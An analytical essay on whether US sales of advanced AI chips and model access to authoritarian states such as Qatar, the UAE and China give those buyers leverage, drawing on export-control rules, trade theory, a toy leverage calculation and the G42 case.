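# Does Selling Frontier AI to Authoritarian States Give Them Leverage over the Technology?

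## What is sold, who buys it and what leverage means

The most capable AI models, called frontier models, run mostly on chips designed by a few American companies, especially Nvidia. Governments and firms in authoritarian states buy or rent these chips and pay for access to the models. Many of these sales need an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer. Washington has tightened and loosened the terms several times since 2022. Critics say the sales give authoritarian states power over a technology that matters for national security. Defenders answer that those states would otherwise build the technology themselves or get it from China, and that Washington can influence customers who depend on American supply.

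Two US decisions, made a week apart in November 2026, illustrate the two views. On the 16th, the government tightened its rules on chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). A week later, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar, a hereditary monarchy, through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026; "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI). If the chips arrive and the data centres fill up, will Washington find it harder to refuse Qatar, or will Qatar find it harder to refuse Washington? The answer depends on who has leverage, which is the ability to change another party's conduct because ending the relationship would harm that party more than it would harm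 you.

### Four forms of sale

"Selling AI" can mean any of four transactions. They differ in how much control passes to the buyer, and so in what the seller can still switch off after the sale.

Selling access to a model over the internet gives the customer the least control. The developer keeps the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on computers it controls. The customer sends in a question or a task and gets back the output. The developer can monitor the traffic, refuse certain requests, and slow down or close an account. A customer whose account is closed can no longer use the model, but it keeps the outputs it has already received. These can be valuable because the customer can train its own model on them, which engineers call distillation.

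Renting chips gives the customer more control. It uses the processing power (compute, for short) of chips in another company's data centre, which export lawyers call remote access, and decides what software to run, including its own models. The operator can end the lease and cut off the compute the same day. But a customer that has trained a model can copy out the weights before then, so ending the lease stops only future training. If the operator is not American, as when a Malaysian company owns the data centre, the US government can restrict the customer only through the operator. It has recently claimed more power to do so. Under the November 2026 rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their operator starts using them to serve restricted customers.

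A buyer that owns its chips decides who uses them and for what, within any conditions it accepted to get them. Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips do not and should not have kill switches. If that is right, the seller cannot remotely shut down a chip in Doha. It can still withhold future shipments, repairs and software support. This threat is weak on the day of delivery and grows with time. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a state cut off from new chips would keep the ones it had bought, but after about two years its rivals' new chips would perform twice as well.

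The Qatar approval covers both owned and rented chips. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. An American operator can cut off a customer that rents its chips, but Qatar controls the land, the power supply and the police, regardless of the contract.

Finally, the buyer may hold the model's weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it can use the model without the developer, alter it, remove its safeguards and copy it again. The developer cannot switch it off and can only decline to supply the next version. With open-weight models, which anyone may download, the developer may not even know who the users are. In January 2025 the US government put an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights, which, as CSIS pointed out, gave developers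 a reason to publish. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that the November 2026 rule removed the control. Developers now avoid exporting closed weights mainly for commercial reasons, because they would be giving away their product.

A state can also combine these forms. If it owns chips and has downloaded a good open-weight model, it can keep using both without a seller's consent, and its only worry would be falling behind.

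### Licences and country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. An exporter first checks the code BIS assigns to each controlled product, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips or 4A090 for computers that contain them. The exporter must then establish where the item is going, who will use it, who ultimately owns that user, and what the item will be used for. If the export needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a published policy. That policy may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or "case by case" review, which leaves BIS broad discretion.

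Licences come with conditions. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press notices list three conditions for one class of chip bound for China: the sale must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, the Chinese purchaser must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. BIS can also waive the licence requirement for named buyers for a limited time. Its approval of two Emirati AI companies, for instance, lapses in April 2027 unless they meet a further condition.

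A licence allows a shipment but does not require it. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that the Commerce Department licensed more than 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million for which sellers had applied. Nvidia said it had since stopped shipping these chips to China, despite holding some licences. Totals of approved chips, for Qatar as well as China, are therefore upper limits on licensed shipments.

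American rules also apply when a chip is re-exported from one foreign country to another or transferred within a country, and they cover many chips that foreign plants make with American technology. BIS had long advised, however, that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and treats the November 2026 rule as a significant departure from it.

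The strictness of the controls depends largely on the destination's country group. Group A:5 contains close allies. Group D:5 contains the states under a US arms embargo, and National Law Review (2026) counts 22 of them, including China, Russia and Iran. Other D groups cover narrower concerns, such as missile technology in D:4. Since October 2023, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), advanced chips have needed a licence for any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in one of two allied groups. The rule covered Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as well as China. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries where every buyer needs a licence before November 2026, and about 45 after it. Elsewhere, the requirement depends on the buyer. Companies with a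 headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau need a licence anywhere in the world.

The published policy can be a poor guide to what happens. In 2023 BIS announced a presumption of approval for most buyers in the Gulf and a presumption of denial for China. But the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that until the approvals of 2025 the United States had prohibited major exports of AI chips to the Gulf states because it feared the chips would end up in China. The presumption of approval seems not to have extended to large orders.

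### How BIS measures a chip

The unit in US rules is total processing performance, or TPP. It is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions a second, times the length in bits of the numbers involved. (A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, the step that AI computation repeats over and over. It counts as two operations, hence the doubling.) Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989.5 trillion of these a second on 8-bit numbers. So:

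TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 runs at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, but its score is the same. The score includes the bit length so that chips that favour short numbers and chips that favour long ones can be compared on one scale.

For a group of chips, BIS adds up the scores. The November 2026 rule lets a foreign data centre provide up to 12 million TPP to companies from China and other embargoed states before its chip supplier needs a licence. According to National Law Review, that equals 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, which score about 54,000 each. Small differences in score can matter near a threshold. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, chips below 21,000 TPP became eligible for case-by-case review when the buyer is Chinese, and AMD's MI325X is just below that limit at 20,919.

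Announced chip counts are a much poorer measure of computing power than they appear. The U.S. Department of Commerce's Qatar announcement did not name the model of the 300,000 chips. They would come to about 4.7 billion TPP if all were H100s and about 16.2 billion if all were B300s. TPP also leaves out memory, which often limits the running of a large model. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 although it carries far more memory.

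### The policy in dates

- October 2022: BIS restricts sales to China of advanced chips and of the equipment to make them.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the technical limits and extends the chip licence to some 40 further countries, the Gulf states among them.
- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration issues Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The "AI Diffusion Rule" sorts the world into three tiers, caps most countries at roughly 50,000 H100 equivalents through 2027, and controls closed model weights.
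- May 2025: the Trump administration says it will not enforce that rule, and two days later agrees a framework for AI cooperation with the UAE.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that approved customers in China may buy Nvidia's H200. The rule follows in January.
- July 2026: BIS moves the UAE into group A:5, with chips licence-free for approved buyers only.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access by Chinese companies, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and, a week after announcing all this, the Commerce Department agrees to the Qatar sale.

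### Which buyers are authoritarian

Freedom House, an American organisation, scores countries each year on political rights and civil liberties and rates them Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Its *Freedom in the World 2025* rates China, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE Not Free, as earlier editions had for years. V-Dem, a research project based in Gothenburg, uses a different method and classes all four as closed autocracies, states where no multiparty election decides who governs. Supporters of the Gulf deals do not contest this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees promise in the American partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia but says that they "are not with democracies".

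The label "authoritarian" is less settled in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies rent much of their foreign compute. Freedom House rates Singapore Partly Free, while V-Dem calls it an electoral autocracy. Thailand dropped from Partly Free to Not Free between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Freedom House survey, but the risk of selling chips there probably didn't jump in the same year.

Another problem is that the indices rate governments, but the buyer may be a ministry, a state-owned firm, a private company or the local branch of an American one. A data centre in Malaysia with one large Chinese tenant raises questions about China that can't be answered from a rating of Malaysia. BIS looks at where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, which is probably the more useful test here too.

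US export rules have never classified buyers by whether their governments are authoritarian, so a restriction on authoritarian buyers as such would require a new distinction. The rules group countries by alliances, embargoes and the risk of diversion, which is the transfer of a controlled item to someone not authorised to have it. The UAE is now in the same country group as close democratic allies. CSIS noted that the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule put Switzerland and India alongside Yemen, and the arms-embargo group that Mondaq listed in 2023 included Cyprus, a democracy and a member of the European Union.

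### Three kinds of leverage

People on both sides of this argument say "leverage" and mean different things by it.

Critics often mean the buyer's leverage over the seller. A buyer provides money, land and electricity, and once the seller relies on these, the buyer can gain influence by threatening to withdraw them. The sums are large. The Commerce Department presents the Qatar sale as a follow-up to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States, and the UAE has promised to match its data centres at home with investment in American ones. The seller is two parties: Nvidia, which wants the order, and the US government, which wants something in return for the licence. A buyer with no leverage over the government may still have some over Nvidia, which can lobby on the buyer's behalf.

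Defenders mean the seller's leverage over the buyer. Its strength depends on what the buyer would have had, and when, if the United States had refused to sell. If no other supplier could fill the order, a cut-off would set the buyer back by years, so the buyer has reason to cooperate. If a Chinese company could deliver something nearly as good within months, the threat is weak. Washington's leverage can therefore weaken within a few years even if the contract stays the same. Even CSET, in a sympathetic analysis, warns that without "sustained U.S. leverage" the Gulf projects could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned". CSIS is more sceptical. It calls it naive to presume that wealthy states will meekly accept dependence, and says a group of them might together build a middling but independent alternative.

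The buyer may also gain leverage over third parties through military or cyber capability. This is a slightly loose use of the word, since a state need not trade with the neighbour it threatens or the dissident it watches. But the controls began with this concern. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) describes the first rules as aimed at China's military and surveillance capabilities, and a later Bureau of Industry and Security notice refers to chips "critical for military advantage". This kind of leverage does not depend on which side could more easily end the trade, because a government that Washington could cut off can still use the chips it has.

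One sale can strengthen both the seller's hold on the buyer and the buyer's power over others. Chips for the UAE, for example, might tie Abu Dhabi more closely to Washington while giving it better tools to use against someone else. Washington could therefore keep its hold on the buyer even if the chips have military uses, but the buyer's dependence would not by itself answer critics who worry about its neighbours.

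## How a sale could shift leverage, and why it might not

The United States has more leverage than most buyers before a sale, because a state that wants large numbers of advanced chips has few other suppliers. Critics and defenders of the sales mostly agree on this, but they disagree about what happens after delivery, when the chips are running in a country whose government controls the land and the power supply.

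### The critics' argument

Critics rarely set out their argument step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Compute is scarce, and a state with more of it will be stronger militarily and economically.
2. A government can seize a data centre on its territory, cut off its power or set conditions for its use.
3. American companies will come to rely on the data centre, or on the host government's money.
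4. The host government will therefore gain a say over who develops the technology and on what terms.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), calling chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Nobody can check that comparison yet, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whom chip controls slow down.

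Scarcity also matters on the seller's side. If American companies would have bought every chip that Nvidia can supply, each one sold abroad is one fewer at home, but if they lacked the money or electricity to use them all, a foreign sale adds to the total. A post in the newsletter ChinaTalk, written soon after the Gulf deals of May 2025 and hostile to them, treats what would otherwise have happened to the chips as a central question.

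In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, names three dangers of putting the largest data centres in Middle Eastern dictatorships. Someone with physical access could steal the model weights, the government could seize the machines and run its own AI on them, or it could merely let the Americans know that it might. He thinks the location of the data centres matters more than that of the chip factories. He compares foreign chip factories to uranium deposits abroad, and foreign data centres to nuclear weapons built and stored there.

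Amodei accepts that a government could expropriate a data centre and use the AI inside it, but he worries about this much less than about China. A state that seized the machines could run a frontier model even if it could not develop the next one. He sees little risk unless the data centres are very large, and concedes that those run by companies from democracies could help democracies compete with China. He still advises caution where the rule of law is weak.

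A government would also have trouble nationalising the chips of several companies and pooling them to train one model, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*. They therefore prefer sales to many buyers over a sale to one state-backed company. In May 2025 they judged that selling tens of thousands of chips over two or three years was a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 H100 equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on track for frontier-scale data centres, and more than a million for a single company by 2027 could be enough for the largest training cluster in the world.

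Cutting the power takes no such skill, but it hurts the Americans only if they have come to rely on the site, and the evidence for that reliance is thinner. CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* says the Gulf states could gain "immense long-term leverage" if the United States fails to expand its own electricity supply and its cloud companies come to depend on Gulf energy to train their models. The usual comparison is with oil. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, warn against a new dependence on the region just after the United States has escaped its dependence on the region's oil. Aschenbrenner compares the risk to the oil dependence of the 1970s.

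Yet Aschenbrenner also calculates that the United States could power the data centres itself. A cluster drawing 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of current US electricity generation, would need about 1,200 new gas wells. A rig drills about three a month, so 40 rigs could finish in ten months. The power plants would cost around $100 billion and take about two years to build, though he admits that making enough turbines would be harder than drilling. If he is roughly right, losing access to the Gulf would delay American companies by some years. That could be serious, but less so than the comparison with oil suggests, because a country without oil deposits cannot produce its own.

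Reliance on money is easier to document. In a 2025 internal message obtained by WIRED, Amodei, a prominent critic of authoritarian power over AI, told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar even though this would "enrich dictators". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East and wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. However, the message concerned investment in a developer rather than chip sales, and a company can need an investor's money without letting the investor set its policy.

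The idea that reliance will lead to a say over the technology is mostly prediction so far. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* predicts that the 2026 loosening of export rules will increase the UAE's influence over US AI policy. This could happen, but it doesn't follow from American reliance alone. A host that threatens to shut down a data centre must also be willing to bear its own losses, and the defenders' argument is based on those losses.

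### The defenders' argument

The best-known defenders of such sales are David Sacks, who led the Gulf negotiations for the Trump administration, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. ChinaTalk scornfully quotes Sacks and summarises Huang. Sacks sees a Gulf company building on American chips as a gain for the American side. He considers the risk of diversion to China "easily addressed" because server racks weigh two tons and an inspector can count them. Huang argues that export controls will not hold China back, and that the United States loses if someone else takes Nvidia's market or builds a replacement for CUDA, the software that programmers use to work with Nvidia's chips. His obvious commercial interest in this view does not make it wrong.

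Think tanks have made the argument in more general terms. The Middle East Institute's *Why US Should Build Data Centers Dubai and Riyadh* warns that if Washington turns away willing partners, China will take its place. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expects the nation that deploys the most compute worldwide to gain leverage over the rules for its use. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, makes a similar case but warns that the leverage is fragile unless Washington can enforce its conditions.

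The argument is that the buyer will get AI from somewhere, that buying from America makes it dependent on America, and that this dependence gives Washington influence. A ChinaTalk post disputes the second claim, arguing that buying American chips need not tie a customer to American models, because the customer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. The post also recalls the old joke that a borrower who owes enough becomes the bank's problem, which implies that a seller can come to depend on a large buyer. Both objections have some force, but the first applies much less to chips than to models. Replacing 100,000 chips means finding another supplier, waiting for delivery and rewriting software.

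A middle position is to sell chips with conditions attached. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* observes that only the United States can currently supply high-end chips at scale, and would therefore make continued access depend on terms such as limits on Gulf investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also favour conditional sales, and thought in 2025 that American leverage was probably as high as it would be for years. Even Amodei proposes something similar. He rejects the aim of spreading American technology around the world, but he would have democracies share chips within a coalition and gradually admit other countries that meet its standards. They would get access as a reward for changes already made, whereas much of the influence in the Gulf deals is supposed to come after the chips arrive.

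### Three meanings of "they would get it anyway"

Defenders of these sales often say that the buyer would get the technology anyway. This can mean that it would build its own, buy from another supplier, or catch up later, and each claim needs different evidence.

To build its own modern AI chips, a state needs a competitive design, a factory able to produce it in quantity, advanced memory and usable software. China is trying to develop all of these. Amodei thinks it will eventually succeed whatever the United States does, but that it is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity. Its progress can be judged by factory output and the share of chips that work. The claim that the Gulf states could build their own chips is much weaker. They can build the data centres and power stations, but nobody seriously suggests that they would soon make the chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy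 add that many would-be AI powers are short of skilled people.

The claim about substitute suppliers requires evidence that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, can deliver enough chips of adequate performance to a customer outside China. Having a product or making an offer isn't enough. Lawfare judged in 2025 that controls on chip-making tools limited the quantity and quality of Chinese production. ChinaTalk notes that China also couldn't use at home any chip it exported. If China is short of chips, an American refusal to sell in the Gulf might therefore lose Washington a customer but also leave Beijing with less compute. Washington wouldn't get that offsetting benefit if China had chips to spare.

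The claim that a refused buyer would catch up later is the easiest of the three to believe, but it does the least to settle whether a sale shifts leverage. In an invented example, one buyer receives 300,000 American chips at the start of 2027. Washington refuses the other, which gets 50,000 substitute chips at that point, each half as powerful, and obtains 300,000 good ones only at the start of 2030. Both buyers then have the chips, but over the previous three years the first has had 900,000 chip-years of computing and the second the equivalent of 75,000, a twelfth as much. Chips that arrive late also matter less, because at the rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimated, the best new chips of 2030 would be about three times as powerful as those of 2027.

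The value of such a delay depends on what happens during it. Amodei expects the decisive period for powerful AI to fall within the years when China is still short of chips. A delay would then give democracies a buffer they could use to develop the technology more carefully. He writes that a delay beyond "a few years" is impossible because China will build its own chips. Someone who expects AI to develop over several decades should value the same delay less. Amodei says he would oppose the sales to China even on that slower timeline, because he doubts they would make China dependent.

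A buyer of American chips may have to accept inspections and limits on its customers, while a buyer of Chinese chips might accept conditions that favour Beijing, and a state that makes its own chips accepts none. Defenders of American sales are right that such a sale can be better for Washington than a Chinese one of the same size and date. To show that it is also better than refusing to sell, they need to say how large the Chinese sale would have been and when it would have happened.

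### What older theories suggest

The defenders' reasoning about this kind of dependence goes back at least to Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, distinguished two ways trade gives a state power. In the "supply effect", imports strengthen a country directly, for instance by giving it materials for war. In the "influence effect", a country gains power over a trading partner because it can stop the trade. The influence effect is larger when the partner gains more from the trade and would find it harder to replace.

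Hirschman's main example was German trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. By 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports. Ending this trade would have been a disaster for Bulgaria but only a nuisance for Germany. Defenders of chip sales hope that the buyer will likewise depend on the United States far more than the United States depends on the buyer.

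Hirschman's analysis also partly supports the critics. The military and surveillance uses of the chips are what he called a supply effect. He also observed that companies that depend on the trade would press their own government to keep the other country happy. Nvidia might do this in Washington, though the companies in his example were in the weaker country.

The critics' theory is closer to the "obsolescing bargain" that the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), mainly with mines and oilfields in mind. Before a foreign company invests, it can go elsewhere, so the host government offers low taxes and other favours. Once the company has sunk its money into a mine it can't move, the host can raise the taxes, rewrite the contract or take the mine. Saudi Arabia took a milder course when it bought out the American owners of Aramco, its oil company, in stages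 between 1973 and 1980.

Unlike copper in the ground, a data centre's chips age. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say they need replacing after three to five years, and for this reason call the threat to refuse future licences Washington's strongest tool. If a host has bought an equal batch every year and each chip lasts four years, a cut-off leaves it with three quarters of its chips after one year and half after two. The host must therefore keep buying, which partly renews the bargain with each batch. Later research gives this some support. In 1987 Stephen Kobrin tested Vernon's idea on manufacturing in developing countries and did not find the built-in decline in the investor's position that was typical of mining.

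But the timing can favour the host. If all the chips arrive together, nearly all of them may still work three years later, so losing access to replacements would barely affect a government that wanted to use them in a crisis lasting weeks or months. And if Amodei is right that the next few years are decisive, a cutoff may take effect only after the period that matters. The short life of chips is therefore a good reason to worry less about a slow erosion of American control, but it offers little protection against a sudden seizure.

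Vernon's theory also assumes that the foreign investor has paid for the project. In some Gulf projects the host pays for the buildings, the power stations and even the chips. The host's money is then sunk in a site that would lose much of its value without American supplies. Where an American cloud company owns the chips, its money is at risk in the way Vernon described. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that the Saudi and Emirati partnerships vary considerably in how much operational control the Americans have and how much sovereignty the host keeps. Over time, the bargain could therefore shift in Washington's favor at some sites and against it at others.

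*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, shifted attention from pairs of countries to networks. Many economic networks have a few hubs through which most traffic passes. Farrell and Newman argue that a state with legal power over a hub can watch what others do (the "panopticon effect") or shut them out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their best-known case is SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012.

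Defenders say the American hold on chip design is such a hub, and that American companies running data centres abroad can also see some of what their customers do. Critics fear that the sales will create new hubs under other governments. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes* corrects both views by pointing out that, while oil comes from particular places, compute depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centres, and no one place contains them all. A Gulf state could restrict American companies' access to energy and sites while Washington restricted the Gulf state's access to chips. Who would give way first depends on how quickly each could replace what it lost.

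### A simple measure

One can write this comparison as a subtraction. Let each side's loss be the harm it would suffer if the relationship ended, on a common scale. Then:

buyer's leverage = seller's loss − buyer's loss

effect of the sale = buyer's leverage with the sale − buyer's leverage without it

A positive figure for leverage means that the buyer has more leverage than the seller. "The seller" here means the United States as a whole, including Nvidia. All the numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning and don't estimate any real country's leverage.

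If the two sides broke off before delivery, the seller would lose 2, since it could sell the chips to someone else, and the buyer would lose 10, since it would get none. Once the site is running, American customers depend on it, so the seller would lose 9. The buyer would keep the chips but lose the replacements and the income, a loss of 6. If a substitute supplier can provide the replacements, the buyer's loss falls to 2.

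Not selling also has two possible cases. If the buyer has no substitute supplier, it is still waiting for American chips, so the losses stay at 2 and 10. If it has one, it has less reason to wait, and its loss might be 2.

| Situation | Seller's loss | Buyer's loss | Buyer's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale, no substitute supplier | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| No sale, substitute supplier | 2 | 2 | 0 |
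| Sale, no substitute supplier | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| Sale, substitute supplier | 9 | 2 | +7 |

If the buyer has no substitute supplier with or without the sale, the sale raises its leverage by 11 points, from −8 to +3. If it has a substitute in both cases, the sale raises its leverage by 7 points, from 0 to +7. The buyer ends up with more leverage when it has a substitute, but the sale adds less because the United States had already lost most of its leverage over the buyer before deciding whether to sell.

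Defenders of selling would object that these comparisons leave out their main point, which is that refusal brings in the substitute supplier and a sale keeps it out. If so, the right comparison is between no sale with a substitute (0) and a sale without one (+3), a shift of only 3. The objection is fair where that premise holds, but it probably holds better for a customer choosing between two foreign suppliers than for China, which is developing its own chips in either case.

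Even the shift of 3 depends on the figure of 9 for the seller's loss. If American companies kept spare capacity elsewhere, so that losing access to the site meant a loss of only 3, the buyer's leverage after the sale would be 3 − 6 = −3, compared with 0 without the sale, and Washington would have gained. The break-even point here is a seller's loss of 6. If the buyer has no substitute supplier with or without the sale, the sale raises its leverage even if the American side never relies on the site, because having the chips cuts the buyer's loss from 10 to 6.

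The score of −8 for a refusal is also questionable, because it assumes that the buyer still hopes for a licence. If Washington has refused for good, the buyer has nothing to lose by ignoring it, and the seller has no order to lose. Leverage is then 0, and the sale shifts it by 3 rather than 11. A government gains little influence from an advantage it never intends to bargain with, although the refusal still keeps the chips from the buyer.

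The subtraction leaves out time, which may be its worst fault. If the host cuts the power, the American operator loses the site that day, while the host's loss of replacement chips mostly comes years later. A buyer could therefore be the stronger side in a short crisis but the weaker side in a long dispute. The measure also gives a score of 0 both to two countries that barely trade and to two that would each lose 9 from a break, though the second pair has far more reason to avoid one.

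### What would tell the two arguments apart

The two sides make different predictions, so evidence could settle part of their disagreement. Testing whether American companies rely on a host country would require knowing what share of their compute is there and how long it would take to move the work elsewhere. A large share, with no spare capacity in other countries, would support the critics. Announced plans are weak evidence of reliance, since a site without chips isn't yet serving any customers.

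If Vernon's theory applies, the host will make its largest concessions before delivery. Afterwards, reporting will become less regular, and Washington will renew licences despite broken conditions. If the defenders are right, the host will keep making sacrifices after the chips arrive. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy list several that an outsider could look for, such as ending joint military exercises with China, keeping Huawei out of mobile networks and restricting investment in Chinese AI. They warn against counting promises of investment in the United States, which often include projects already under way.

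If the US government never withholds a licence, it is hard to tell which side has leverage. The buyer may be complying, or American companies may have too much to lose. Cases in which the government did stop or delay supplies are more informative, especially if the site was already running and the buyer had to choose between changing its conduct and finding another supplier.

The best evidence of what would happen without a sale is what buyers did when the United States refused them. The threat of refusal gave the United States some leverage if buyers waited, came back with concessions or made do with much less, but refusal achieved little if they soon had working substitutes in comparable numbers.

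## The United Arab Emirates

The UAE is a good test of both arguments because Washington has changed its terms there several times in a few years. It held back large chip orders, then approved some under strict conditions, then dropped most of those conditions. The main buyer is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) lists Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake among G42's investors. Core42, G42's cloud division, rents out compute. MGX is Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund.

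### G42 drops Huawei

G42 used to deal with Huawei and other Chinese companies, which worried American lawmakers. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), it cut those ties in November 2023. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that G42's promise to divest from Huawei cleared the way for a partnership with Microsoft. In 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Biden administration also licensed some Nvidia chips for G42.

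This is the best evidence in the Emirati case that American supply gives Washington leverage. G42 gave up suppliers it was already using, and did so before it had many American chips. Its conduct during later delays suggests the same. When its licences stalled in 2025, G42 looked for alternatives, but Semafor lists only computing capacity in the United States and chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, all American companies. EnterpriseAM notes that AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same US approvals. G42 may have had a Chinese offer that it kept quiet, but it does not seem to have used one to pressure Washington.

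The break with China bound only one company, G42. Adia and Mubadala, two Emirati state funds, still invest in China, and Just Security mentions reports of G42's ties to Huawei as a possible reason the State Department still had doubts in 2025.

### The 2025 agreement and the first licence

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the US and UAE governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. It centred on a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) describes the first large part, Stargate UAE, as a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

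The chips took much longer than the announcements suggested. In October 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the UAE agreed to reciprocal investments. Smith said that Microsoft had to satisfy "very strict conditions". G42 got its own licence in November for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product. Humain, a Saudi company, got a licence for the same amount on the same day.

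The Commerce Department said that both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. G42 said that its own compliance framework, which BIS guidelines allow for, would govern how it used the chips. It had earlier told Semafor that its measures offered verifiable assurance against diversion. Its data centres use only hardware made in Western countries, and it keeps the computers physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems so that an intruder cannot reach the computers through them. The Middle East Institute asked the department to publish the requirements because investors need certainty. Publication would also let outsiders check whether G42 had met them, which only the two governments and the companies can do now.

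Few chips had arrived by the summer of 2026. G42 had at one point sought 100,000 a year, but according to Just Security, it had received only a "first batch", of unstated size, before the rules changed in July.

### What 5 gigawatts would hold

The campus plans are in gigawatts and the licences are in chips, so comparing them requires a conversion rate. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of the licensed chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, which works out to about 2.9 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The Middle East Institute's figure is roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts each. The table uses both rates and converts the results to H100 equivalents, assuming that one GB300 has the same TPP as one B300, about 3.4 times that of an H100.

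| Site | Chips at 350 per megawatt | Chips at 500 per megawatt | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-megawatt data centre | 35,000 | 50,000 | 120,000–170,000 |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | 350,000 | 500,000 | 1.2–1.7 million |
| Whole campus, 5 gigawatts | 1.75 million | 2.5 million | 6.0–8.5 million |

TPP overstates the newer chip's performance on work that needs 8-bit numbers, because the chip's score is based on 4-bit numbers. For that work, the figures in the last column should be about a third lower. Even then, Stargate UAE would approach or exceed the million H100 equivalents that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought could be enough for the largest training cluster in the world.

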